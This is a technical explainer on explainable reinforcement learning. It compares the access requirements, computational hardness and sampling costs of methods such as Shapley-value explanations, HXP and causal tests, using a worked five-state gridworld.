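# Access requirements and sampling cost of explanation methods for reinforcement learning policies

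## What explaining a policy can require

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The policy is often a neural network, and a person can learn almost nothing about why the agent chose an action by reading the network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices.

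*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Of the 238 that fall directly within the field, only 55 compare their method with another explanation method. Such comparisons are probably difficult partly because the methods need different kinds of access. Some use a log of past episodes. Others need a simulator that can be reset to a chosen moment, or the exact probabilities that govern the environment. An analyst who has only the log cannot use a method that needs the simulator.

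### A gridworld with five states

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given a state and an action. A transition model gives those probabilities explicitly. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on, sometimes discounted so that later rewards count for less.

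*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses an example small enough to check by hand. States 2, 3 and 4 form a column with the goal at its top, and state 1 is to the left of state 2. The agent observes two features, its x- and y-coordinates. Every action gives a reward of −1, including a move into a wall, which leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the goal adds 10. Episodes start in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The best policy goes East from state 1 and North from everywhere else.

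| State | (x, y) | Action | Return from here | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | East | 6 | 1/7 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | North | 7 | 2/7 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | North | 8 | 2/7 |
| 4 | (2, 3) | North | 9 | 2/7 |

The last column gives the steady-state distribution, which is how often the policy visits each state over a long run where a new episode starts each time it reaches the goal. Half of all episodes include state 1 and every episode includes the other three states, so an episode has an average of 3.5 state visits, including 0.5 visits to state 1.

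A rollout is one run of a policy from a chosen starting state. From state 1, the rollout is East, North, North, North, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +9, which sum to the return of 6. Nothing here is random once the episode has started, so one rollout is enough to find the return from a state. In most environments, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so a single rollout gives only one sample of the possible returns.

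### What people ask about a policy

Saulières sorts explanations by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide them slightly differently, with a separate category for the training experiences and parts of the decision process that led to the current behaviour. Most methods in either scheme address one of four questions.

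The question of which inputs drove an action can be about behaviour, outcome or prediction. Suppose the agent is in state 1 and x is hidden. Given only that y = 1, it could be in state 1 or in state 2, which it visits twice as often. For behaviour, averaging the policy over those two states by visit share lowers the probability of East from 1 to 1/3. For outcome, if the agent acted on those averaged probabilities whenever it was in state 1, its return from there would fall from 6 to 4. For prediction, an observer who knew only y would predict a return of 6⅔, the weighted average of the two states' returns, 6 and 7. Beechey and colleagues therefore separate the three kinds of explanation and divide each quantity among the features with Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features. The three kinds of explanation also have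 different requirements. Averaging the policy requires the policy itself and the visit shares, while calculating the outcome also requires some way of finding out what the environment does next.

Explaining a policy can require identifying which step decided an episode. Saulières counts only 13 works that explain sequences, the fewest for any target. One of them, EDGE, trains a model to predict an episode's final reward and identifies the time steps that mattered, such as those that led to a loss in Pong. Another approach scores an action's importance by how much more likely a chosen condition is to hold later after that action than after the alternatives.

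One kind of counterfactual describes what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If it had gone North from state 1, for example, it would have hit the wall, lost a move and finished with 5. Another kind identifies a nearby state in which the agent would have chosen another action. This requires a set of plausible states and the policy's response to each, but it doesn't require stepping the environment.

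An explanation may need to describe what the policy does overall. In the gridworld, a decision tree with one split describes the policy completely, since the agent goes East if x = 1 and North otherwise. For larger policies, researchers fit a simpler surrogate that imitates the original, or choose a few informative episodes to show to a person.

### Kinds of access

Recorded episodes, which list states, actions and rewards, are enough to estimate visit shares and to fit a surrogate to the logged actions. But the gridworld policy never goes North from state 1, so no number of its own episodes will show what happens after that move. Episodes from another policy might include it. Data collected by the policy being explained is called on-policy, and data from any other policy is called off-policy. Off-policy data can cover more actions, but it gives the visit shares of the policy that collected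 it, not of the one being explained.

A policy query is one evaluation of the policy on one input, with no environment step. Queries let an analyst change the input and see how the output changes. Perturbation-based saliency maps, for example, are made by blurring a patch of the image, querying the policy again, and recording how much its output changed. The changed input may not be a possible state. Combining x from state 1 with y from state 4 gives (1, 3), a square that does not exist, but the network will still return an action for it. Beechey and colleagues consider such outputs uninterpretable and prefer to average over states that the policy visits, so their version of a method that seems to need only queries also needs episodes.

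Access to the policy's internals adds gradients and, for some agents, value estimates. Grad-CAM, a common technique for image networks, produces a whole saliency map from one forward and one backward pass, whereas perturbation needs a query for every patch. HIGHLIGHTS, a method for summarising a policy, uses value estimates to rank states by the gap between the best and worst actions' expected returns. In state 1 the gap is 6 − 5 = 1. In state 2 it is 7 − 5 = 2, because going West there wastes two moves. A user can read these values directly from an agent that stores action values, subject to any errors in its estimates, but not from a network that outputs only action probabilities.

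With fresh interaction, the analyst can run the policy, or an altered copy, from the usual starting point. This produces as much on-policy data as the budget allows. The altered copy can try North in state 1, but only when it happens to be in that state, and it cannot undo the action afterwards. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) calls such access "irreversible". The wait for state 1 is short in a world where half of all episodes start there, but in an environment whose states are camera images, the same state may never recur.

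A resettable simulator removes the wait because the analyst can return it to state 1 before each trial of North or East, as often as needed. Any difference in the average results then comes from the action. An editable simulator also accepts states that no episode has reached and changes to the world itself. For example, moving the goal to the top of a new left-hand column would show that this policy ignores the goal and steers by coordinates alone, which repeating ordinary episodes would never reveal.

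With a transition model and the reward function, a method can calculate expected returns from equations instead of estimating them by sampling. For the outcome figure above, with x hidden, the agent in state 1 goes North with probability 2/3 and stays put, or goes East with probability 1/3 and then collects 7. Its expected return V therefore satisfies V = −1 + (2/3)V + (1/3)·7, which gives exactly V = 4. Rollouts would only give estimates near 4. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) points out that a sampler provides next states but not their probabilities. *AI Planning* (2024) notes that sampling is the usual approach when there are too many possible next states to enumerate.

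The ability to retrain is a different kind of requirement. Reward decomposition, which splits the reward into meaningful parts so that a person can see which part favoured an action, requires the designer to make the split before learning starts. Retraining can also show what an agent would achieve without a given feature, but Beechey and colleagues warn that this solves a new optimisation problem and may reveal little about the original agent. Their warning holds in the gridworld. A memoryless agent retrained to see only y does best by going East about 41% of the time in the bottom row, but the original policy, averaged over the states it might be in, goes East 33% of the time.

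### Why there is no single ranking

Reinforcement learning theorists have names for several of these arrangements, which *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) defines. In online interaction, the learner submits a policy and receives an episode from the usual starting states. A local simulator also lets the learner reset to any state it has already encountered. A generative model accepts any state and action and returns a sampled reward and next state; *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that each draw is independent. An ordinary resettable simulator is a local simulator. A generative model requires an editable simulator, or at least one that accepts arbitrary states.

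Local simulators are common in practice but little exploited. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), almost all research on learning algorithms assumes feedback from whole trajectories only, even when a simulator is available. Exceptions include Go-Explore, which, according to *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023), relied on returning to earlier states to do well at Atari games that are hard to explore.

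*A Unifying Framework* ranks types of access to the environment's dynamics alone, from strongest to weakest: explicit probabilities at any state, samples at any state, and samples along a path that can't return to earlier states. The ranking holds because each type can be used to simulate the ones below it. Stronger access is usually also harder to obtain.

The order does not extend to other kinds of access. A perfect transition model contains no information about the policy, and gradients contain none about the environment. Recorded training data may document experiences that shaped the policy, which no simulator can identify. The order is incomplete even for access to the environment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also consider a learner who receives a distribution of useful starting states. If the policy class is closed under improvement and the distribution covers the state space well,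 a classical algorithm learns efficiently. They prove that no algorithm can match this with the same kind of policy class and a generative model when a good distribution exists but the learner isn't given it. The learner can query a generative model at any state, but has to know which states to query. These theorems concern learning a good policy, so they apply to explaining a fixed one only by analogy, though someone choosing which states to explain faces a similar problem.

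Some kinds of access have partial substitutes. Rollouts from a resettable simulator can stand in for missing value estimates, and querying the policy on many slightly changed inputs can approximate a gradient. In a small environment, enough samples of every state and action can approximate the transition model. Each substitute removes one access requirement but requires more environment steps or policy queries.

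### Units of cost

Most of what explanation methods consume can be measured in five units. A policy query is one evaluation of the policy on one input. An environment step is one action in the environment or simulator and the resulting state. A training update is one adjustment of a model's weights. A retraining is a complete new training run for an agent, including all its steps and updates. Wall-clock time is how long the user waits.

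Adding these up gives a meaningless total, partly because they overlap. Finding the return after North in state 1 takes five environment steps and four policy queries, since the analyst forces the first action and the policy supplies the rest. The resources they require also vary independently. A step in the gridworld is a table lookup and takes less computation than evaluating almost any network. A step in a detailed physics simulation can take far more, and a step on a real robot takes real time and may break something. Wall-clock time puts everything on one scale, but only for one machine and one implementation. A graphics processor can evaluate a batch of a thousand independent queries in not much more time than a single query, whereas the steps within a rollout must run in sequence.

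The meaning of "sample" varies between papers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count one episode, or the remainder of one, as a sample. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a sample from a generative model is a single transition, so one sample from online interaction corresponds to H generative-model samples, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The thesis ignores this difference because factors of that size don't matter for its purposes. They do matter to anyone who can collect only a limited number of transitions. With episodes of 1,000 steps, two statements that a method "needs 10,000 samples" can differ by a factor of a thousand in the number of transitions.

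The resources used for set-up must be counted separately from those used for each explanation. Estimating the gridworld's visit shares takes some episodes, but every later explanation of the same policy can reuse the estimates. Perturbation saliency needs almost no set-up, but it needs new queries for each explanation. Amortised methods train a model once, and each later explanation then takes only a forward pass. If set-up uses F units of a resource and reduces the amount needed per explanation from c to d of the same units, the savings offset the set-up after F/(c − d) explanations. A new policy generally means repeating the set-up, which matters to a developer who wants explanations throughout training.

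Explaining a policy can also take less new sampling for someone with access to the agent's training. Training may leave value estimates and a replay buffer, the store of past steps from which many algorithms learn. Beechey and colleagues suggest learning their visit distribution from such a buffer, which reduces the need for new interaction, although the buffer is partly off-policy because it also holds steps from earlier versions of the policy. Saulières describes a method by Cruz and colleagues that updates each state's probability of success while the agent trains, so its explanations are nearly ready when training ends. Someone who receives only the finished policy would have to estimate those probabilities from new rollouts or retrain the agent.

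## Theory: when exact explanations cannot be computed

Exact explanations of the five-state gridworld take a few lines of arithmetic. In a larger environment, the same arithmetic could take centuries, or be impossible because nobody can list the states. How quickly the computation grows depends on the kind of explanation and on the algorithm, since the most direct method often needs far more computation than the most efficient one.

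### The Shapley formula

To divide a quantity among n features, the Shapley formula needs a characteristic function v, where v(C) is the quantity's value when only the features in the subset C are available. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out i. The first bracket is a weight. If someone reveals the features one at a time in random order, it is the probability that the features in C, and no others, come before i. With two features, both weights are 1/2.

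Smaller subsets matter because features can be redundant. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 seats, in which parties A and B hold 49 each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a majority. Any two parties can pass a vote, so a method that only removed one party at a time from the full parliament would score all three at zero. The Shapley formula also counts what happens in smaller coalitions and gives each party 1/3. In their similar example of a self-driving car, a road sign shows a direction and a distance, either of which identifies the correct turn. Hiding one has no effect on the action, but the Shapley formula still gives each feature half the credit.

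Shapley values are also the only division of credit that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole change, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted mixture of two policies are the same weighted mixture of each policy's shares.

### Three quantities to divide

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, introduced a framework called SVERL that applies the formula to policies. The 2025 version has a separate characteristic function for each of behaviour, prediction and outcome. Let p(s′ | C) be the share of visits that state s′ receives among all the states that agree with the current state s on the features in C. For behaviour, the characteristic function is an average over those states:

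v(C) = Σ p(s′ | C) × π(s′, a)

where π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s′. Prediction uses the same average, with the estimated return from s′ in place of π(s′, a). For outcome, v(C) is the expected return from s if the agent uses the averaged action probabilities whenever it is in s and follows its original policy everywhere else.

In state 1 of the gridworld, where the agent goes East, the calculation gives:

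| Available features | Behaviour (probability of East) | Prediction (estimated return) | Outcome (expected return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/7 | 54/7 | 0 |
| y only | 1/3 | 20/3 | 4 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Shapley value of x** | 16/21 | −25/21 | 4 |
| **Shapley value of y** | 2/21 | −11/21 | 2 |

For example, the outcome values are ½(6 − 0) + ½(6 − 4) = 4 for x and ½(4 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 2 for y.

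The policy goes East whenever x = 1 and does not depend on y, yet y gets a small share of the credit for behaviour because learning that y = 1 raises the chance that the agent is in state 1 from 1/7 to 1/3. Filling in the missing features independently of the available ones would give y no credit, but would require querying the policy at squares that don't exist.

Explaining behaviour or prediction exactly requires an average over states for every subset. Explaining outcomes also requires the behaviour average, because that average determines how the altered policy acts. It then requires the exact return of the altered policy, which means solving a system with one equation per state.

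Explaining the value estimates does not explain performance, although it would take less computation. The 2023 paper uses another gridworld to show why. The best action is North in all four states, and the returns are 8, 8, 9 and 9. In state 1, y gets a prediction value of −0.5, because learning that y = 1 lowers the expected return from 8.5 to 8. But the agent would go North and collect 8 whether or not it knew y, so the correct outcome value for y is zero.

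### Counting the terms

The direct method of explaining behaviour or prediction goes through all the states once for each subset of features. Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) gives the computational complexity of one explanation as O(2ⁿ × |S|), where |S| is the number of states.

The table below shows the results of this calculation for environments from the two 2025 papers. Mastermind is a code-breaking game, and the three digits give the length of the code, the number of guesses and the size of the alphabet. The Minesweeper board has 16 squares and two mines. The last column assumes a speed of a billion terms a second.

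| Environment | Features | States | Terms per explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-222 | 8 | 53 | 13,568 | 14 microseconds |
| Minesweeper, 4 × 4 | 16 | about 175,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 11 seconds |
| Mastermind-443 | 24 | at least 4.3 × 10⁷ | about 7 × 10¹⁴ | 8 days |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ | about 2 × 10²² | 600,000 years |

These figures are not lower bounds, because the direct method repeats a lot of work. An analyst can group the states in a single pass by which feature values they share with the explained state, add up each group, and then combine the group totals into all 2ⁿ subset totals, one feature at a time. This takes roughly n × (|S| + 2ⁿ) operations. Minesweeper then needs about 4 million operations instead of 11 billion, and Mastermind-463 needs about 10¹³, which would take a few hours.

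For Mastermind-463, getting the inputs is then the harder part. The analyst would need the exact visit share of each of 280 billion states and a policy query for each one. States that the policy never visits have a share of zero and drop out of the average, so the number of states that matter depends on the policy. There are only 81 possible codes (3⁴), so a policy that never randomises can visit at most 81 × 6 = 486 states before its games end. A policy that still explores a little can reach all 280 billion.

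The 2ⁿ remains in either case because the formula uses every subset of features. With 36 features, each explanation requires 69 billion subsets. With 60, it requires about 10¹⁸, which is too many to evaluate even if the policy visits only a few states.

Outcome explanations take more computation because each subset produces a different altered policy. Beechey and Şimşek say that covering every state and subset means solving 2ⁿ × |S| separate problems. In Mastermind-222 that means 13,568 policy evaluations, whereas the 13,568 items for behaviour were single terms. In their larger domains, exact computation was feasible only for behaviour and prediction. Beechey and colleagues likewise estimated the outcome values for Minesweeper from rollouts, and they describe that game as at the limit of exact Shapley computation.

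This cost also has a shortcut, because the altered policy differs from the original in only one state. For each action a in that state, let R(a) be the expected reward that the agent collects before it either returns to the state or finishes the episode, and let ρ(a) be the probability that it returns. If μ(a) is the averaged probability of choosing a, then without discounting the expected return is

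V = Σ μ(a) R(a) / (1 − Σ μ(a) ρ(a))

In state 1 of the gridworld, going North yields a reward of −1 and always leads back, so R = −1 and ρ = 1. Going East yields 6 and never leads back. With x hidden, the formula gives (−2/3 + 6/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 4, as before. R and ρ don't depend on which features are hidden, so the analyst can calculate them once and reuse them for every subset. Explaining a state then requires solving two systems of equations instead of 2ⁿ. Each system still has one unknown per state of the environment and requires a transition model, so the shortcut helps most when there are many features but few enough states to list.

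### The importance of one action

The computation needed to score an action by its consequences grows with the number of steps looked ahead rather than the number of features. *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr) presents a method called History eXplanation via Predicates (HXP). A predicate is a condition that is true or false of any state, such as "the agent is in a hole". The user supplies a recorded episode and a predicate, and HXP finds the actions that mattered most for making the predicate true.

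HXP first calculates the utility of each action available in a state, which is the probability that the predicate holds k steps later if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The importance of the action taken is its utility minus the average utility of the alternatives, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In state 1 of the gridworld, East is the only action that allows the agent to reach the goal in four moves, so its importance for reaching the goal is 1 − 0 = 1. HXP applies only to deterministic policies and needs the transition model.

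In the gridworld, each action has only one possible future. In a random environment with b possible next states at every step, a horizon of k steps gives bᵏ scenarios. Connect4, in which two players drop tokens into seven columns, has up to seven next states because the opponent can reply in any column. A horizon of 5 gives up to 7⁵ = 16,807 scenarios, and a horizon of 12 gives up to 7¹², or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰. To explain a 12-action episode, HXP compares each action with up to six alternatives, which can require 84 utilities and more than 10¹² scenarios.

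But many scenarios pass through the same states, so an algorithm can merge them instead of following each one separately. One test environment, Frozen Lake, is a 10 by 10 grid on which a move can slip to either side, so b = 3 and twelve steps give 531,441 scenarios. But the grid has only 100 positions, and updating all their probabilities takes at most 300 multiplications a step, or 3,600 in total. The number of scenarios is an obstacle only when there are also too many states to list, as in Connect4.

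### Why no general shortcut is likely

Saulières and colleagues prove that calculating these utilities exactly is as hard as counting the k-cliques in a graph. A k-clique is a set of k vertices in which every two are connected. They prove this by converting the counting problem into an HXP calculation.

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves around a graph of n vertices. At each step, the agent colours its current vertex red, then jumps to a random vertex that isn't red yet. After k steps there are k red vertices, including the one where it started. The predicate is that the red vertices form a clique. An algorithm can check this quickly for any single state by looking at every pair of red vertices.

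Every set of k vertices that includes the starting one is equally likely to end up red, so the probability that the predicate holds is the number of k-cliques containing the starting vertex divided by the number of such sets. Take a triangle A, B, C with a fourth vertex D attached only to C, and let k = 3. Starting from A, the other two red vertices are B and C, B and D, or C and D. Only the first pair completes a triangle, so the probability is 1/3. It is also 1/3 from B and from C, and zero from D. Multiplying each probability by 3, the number of possible sets, and adding the results gives 3. This total counts each triangle once from each of its three corners, so the graph contains 3/3 = 1 triangle. Anyone who could calculate these probabilities quickly could therefore count cliques quickly.

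Computing exact HXP scores is #W[1]-hard with the horizon k as the parameter, which means it is at least as hard as counting k-cliques in a graph. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time f(k) × Nᶜ, where N is the size of the input, f(k) may grow explosively, and the exponent c stays fixed as k grows. Theorists widely believe that counting k-cliques is not fixed-parameter tractable. If they are right, no algorithm can compute exact HXP scores within this kind of running time on every environment. A companion proof shows that even deciding whether any reachable state satisfies the predicate is W[1]-hard, which is the equivalent for yes-or-no questions.

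This is a worst-case result about environments with a short description and a huge number of states. A graph is enough to describe the clique environment, but each state specifies which vertices are red, so a graph with 100 vertices gives more than 10³⁰ states. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the calculation for Frozen Lake, which takes little compute.

The hardness result also concerns exact scores, not estimates. If a graph of 100 vertices contains a single clique of 10, the predicate holds with a probability of about 1 in 1.7 trillion from a vertex inside the clique. A thousand rollouts would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, which is very close to the true probability but can't show whether the clique exists. Most users of HXP want to know which action shifted the odds noticeably, and estimates can answer that. The hardness matters more to someone investigating a very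 rare failure.

The paper's own remedy for long horizons is to explore every possible transition for the first part of the horizon, then assume that each of the last m transitions has its most likely result. This requires no sampling and reduces the number of scenarios from bᵏ to about bᵏ⁻ᵐ. It relies on the ignored scenarios not changing the scores much, which isn't guaranteed. In Frozen Lake, a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.6, so four moves in a row do so only 13% of the time.

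### Working backwards with a short horizon

Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, propose a different remedy, B-HXP. It scores only the last l actions of the episode, exactly and with a horizon of l. It keeps the most important action and goes back to the state in which the agent took it. It then replaces the original predicate with one that describes what was useful about that state, and repeats the process on the l actions before that state. It stops when it has covered the whole episode or selects a state with a utility of zero.

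In the example, a man called Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads. The user wants to know why he isn't hungry at the end. With l = 4, the most important of the last four actions is eating. Bob was hungry and had a full fridge just before eating, so this becomes the new predicate. Of the four actions before the meal, shopping was the most important for making that predicate true.

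The horizon no longer grows with the length of the episode. With l = 3 in Connect4, computing a utility requires 7³ = 343 scenarios, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁰ for a 12-step horizon. But B-HXP also has to compute the intermediate predicates, which is a hard problem too.

To create a predicate from a state s, B-HXP looks for a small set of features that explains why s was useful. It fixes those features at their values in s and checks the states that share them. The set passes if at least a fraction δ of those states have a utility as high as that of s. The full definition combines every minimal set that passes, and there can be a huge number of them. Saulières and colleagues construct a case with n features in which any half of the first n − 1 features passes, which gives 184,756 minimal sets when n = 21.

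B-HXP therefore finds only one such set of features. It starts with all n features and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a feature out if the remaining set still passes the test. This takes n tests, but each one requires counting states. The paper proves that this counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

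The proof uses perfect matchings. Suppose there are as many people as jobs, and each person can do only some of the jobs. A perfect matching gives each person a different job that they can do. Each feature is the job given to one person, and a state is good if no two people have the same job. With no features fixed, the fraction of good states is the number of perfect matchings divided by the number of possible combinations. Repeating the test with different values of δ determines that fraction, and therefore the number of perfect matchings, which is known to be #P-hard to compute.

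B-HXP's complexity bound has the form f(n) × bˡ × k, where n is the number of features and k is the length of the episode. If n and l are fixed, doubling the length of the episode doubles this bound but squares the forward method's bᵏ. Saulières and colleagues also say that counting states takes less computation than counting scenarios. That seems true for long episodes with small states, but not in general. A Connect4 board has 42 squares with three possible contents each, which gives about 10²⁰ combinations, most of them impossible positions. There are only about 10¹⁰ scenarios of 12 steps.

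In practice, B-HXP avoids the full count by testing each removal on a sample of states, at most 10 in the paper's examples. The scores are exact for the predicates it uses, but the predicates after the first are approximations. With 10 samples and δ = 0.8, a feature set that should fail because only 60% of the matching states are good would pass about one time in six.

### Changing several actions at once

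HXP changes one action and lets the policy continue. Saulières and colleagues mention a method by Tsirtsis and others that instead generates optimal counterfactual trajectories, the best alternative versions of an episode that differ from the recorded one in at most a set number of actions.

If the states are few enough to list and the probabilities are known, dynamic programming can find the best plan without trying every alternative. It works backwards from the end of the episode and fills in a table with the best achievable return for each combination of time step, state and number of changes left. In a 50-step episode with seven actions available at each step, there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ ways to change up to five of the actions taken. For 1,000 states, the table has only 50 × 1,000 × 6 = 300,000 entries, and filling in each one means comparing seven actions.

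However, a counterfactual about a particular episode requires an assumption about how the randomness works, in addition to the transition probabilities. Suppose that an agent on the frozen lake tried to go up and slipped to the right. The transition model gives the chance of slipping on a fresh attempt, but it doesn't determine whether the agent would also have slipped if it had tried to go left at that moment.

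The table also becomes impractical when the state includes numbers that can take a vast range of values. Suppose the state is a time step and a running total. At each step the agent can add that step's number or skip it, and it gets a reward only if the final total exactly equals a target. In the recorded episode it always skipped. Finding the best alternative, with no limit on the number of changed actions, requires determining whether some of the numbers add up to the target. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Fifty steps can produce 2⁵⁰ different totals, or about 10¹⁵, and the table would need a row for each. The problem is hard even though this environment has no randomness and tracks only one number besides the time step.

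### Testing for causes

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) tests whether particular variables caused an action, instead of averaging over subsets. It uses a structural causal model, which is a set of equations describing how some variables determine others.

Under their definition, a set of variables X is a weak cause of an action if two conditions hold. First, some other value of X would have changed the action, possibly together with changes to a second set of variables, W. Second, the actual value of X is enough to produce the action, whether or not any of the changes to W are made and whatever values the remaining variables take. An actual cause is a weak cause with no unnecessary variables. Its responsibility is 1/(1 + |W|), so a cause that requires no changes to other variables has a responsibility of 1.

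In state 1 of the gridworld, changing x from 1 to 2 changes the action from East to North, and x = 1 produces East whatever y is. So x is a cause with a responsibility of 1. Changing y alone does not change the action. Changing x as well does, but x = 2 produces North even with y at its actual value, so y fails the second condition. Under this test, y is therefore not a cause of East, although its Shapley value for behaviour was 2/21.

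Nashed and colleagues show that this kind of analysis is exact in any environment with discrete states when the causes considered are features of the state. The features determine the state and the state determines the action, so the causal graph has three layers regardless of how the environment behaves afterwards.

A user may also want to know whether a reward, a transition probability or the value of a later state caused the action. For these questions, their exact method covers only layered environments, in which every route from one state to another takes the same number of steps. These include environments with a fixed time limit and those whose possible futures form a tree. The five-state gridworld isn't layered, because walking into a wall creates a loop. Adding a step counter to the state would remove the loop but multiply the number of states by the length of the episode. For other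 environments, they use approximate methods.

Exact explanations can require a lot of computation. To confirm directly that the content of one Minesweeper square is enough to produce an action, an analyst would have to query the policy on every combination of contents for the other 15 squares. Each can be unopened or show 0, 1 or 2, so there are up to 4¹⁵ boards to query, or about 1.1 × 10⁹, though the analyst can stop at the first counterexample. The model for rewards and transitions has one reward variable and one transition variable for every combination of state, action and next state. In Minesweeper that makes about 4.9 × 10¹¹ of each, nearly all of them for transitions that can't happen.

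For problems of this size, Nashed and colleagues propose MeanRESP, an algorithm that can run at different levels of approximation. They derive worst-case running times for their exact and approximate methods, and analyse how many samples approximate MeanRESP needs and how often it makes errors. MeanRESP can also test the inputs of a neural network for causes. But a policy network doesn't represent rewards or transition probabilities explicitly, so an analyst who has only the network can't test those.

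## Theory: how many samples an estimate needs

An analyst who can't compute an expected outcome exactly can run the policy many times and average the results. The average will differ from the true value by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it can be far off. If N independent rollouts each give an outcome between a and b, the probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most

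2 exp(−2Nε² / (b − a)²)

Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable risk of a miss, and solving for N gives the number of rollouts:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) × (b − a)² / (2ε²)

*Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) uses this formula to estimate expected rewards. The formula also works for the utilities in HXP, where each rollout scores 1 if the predicate holds after k steps and 0 otherwise, so b − a = 1. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, N must be at least ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, so one estimate takes 738 rollouts.

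The sample-size formula does not depend on the number of states or possible futures. For example, 738 rollouts can represent up to 14 billion scenarios in Connect4 with a horizon of 12.

| Error | Rollouts at 95% confidence | Rollouts at 99% confidence | Environment steps at 95%, with 50-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 | 9,250 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 36,900 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 922,250 |

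Improving accuracy adds far more rollouts than raising confidence. Halving the error requires four times as many rollouts, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only 44% more.

These counts hold for every possible distribution of outcomes in the range, so they are usually higher than necessary. Even for an event that happens half the time, which is the hardest case, the usual normal approximation gives 385 rollouts instead of 738. A one-sided guarantee also reduces the count, from 738 to 600, because 1/δ replaces 2/δ in the formula. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses the one-sided version of the inequality because it needs only lower bounds on the transition probabilities it estimates.

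### Horizons and returns

A longer horizon makes each rollout longer and, if the outcome is a return, can also widen the outcome's range. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the return over H steps is between 0 and H. Keeping the error at 0.05 then takes H² times as many rollouts as a one-step horizon would, and H³ times as many environment steps. For H = 10, that means 73,778 rollouts and about 738,000 steps.

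An error as small as 0.05 is rarely necessary when the return can reach 10. If the acceptable error is 5% of the range, 738 rollouts are enough at any horizon H, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to H. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification* recommends stating the error as a fraction of the range, because the true range is usually unknown and limits based on the largest and smallest reward per step may be too conservative to be useful.

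Some returns have no finite range. With x hidden in state 1 of the gridworld, the agent walks into the wall with probability 2/3 at each attempt, so it can lose any number of moves before it gets out. Hoeffding's inequality applies here only if the analyst cuts the rollouts short. For Chebyshev's inequality, the analyst must know only the variance σ² or an upper limit on it. *Sensitivity Analysis on Policy-Augmented Graphical Hybrid Models with Shapley Value Estimation* (2024) uses this inequality to derive a count of σ²/(δε²). The variance in this example is 6, so 6/(0.05 × 0.25) = 480 rollouts are enough to estimate the expected return of 4 to within 0.5.

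### Comparing two actions

The importance of an action is a difference between two utilities, so errors in both affect it. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all the rollouts together shows that 1,476 rollouts for each of two actions, or 2,952 in total, are enough to estimate the difference to within 0.05. That is four times as many as for a single utility.

Additional alternatives don't increase the total number of rollouts. The errors in their estimates are independent and partly cancel when averaged, so with six alternatives in Connect4, the analyst can run 1,476 rollouts for the action taken and 246 for each alternative. Scoring a 12-action episode then takes about 35,000 rollouts, or 425,000 environment steps with a horizon of 12, whereas the direct exact method could need more than 10¹² scenarios. The rollouts require a resettable simulator but not the transition model.

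Running both actions with the same random numbers can reduce the cost. If X and Y are the two outcomes, the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Suppose that one action succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. If the rollouts are independent, their covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. If both rollouts instead get the same slips and the same opponent replies, and the better action succeeds whenever the worse one does, the outcomes differ only 10% of the time and the variance falls to 0.09. Chebyshev's inequality then gives a sample size of 720 pairs, or 1,440 rollouts, which is about half of the 2,952 above.

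Hoeffding's inequality does not reflect this improvement, because it uses only the range, and the difference within a pair can still be anything from −1 to 1. The number of pairs it requires rises to 2,952, because the two rollouts in a pair are no longer independent.

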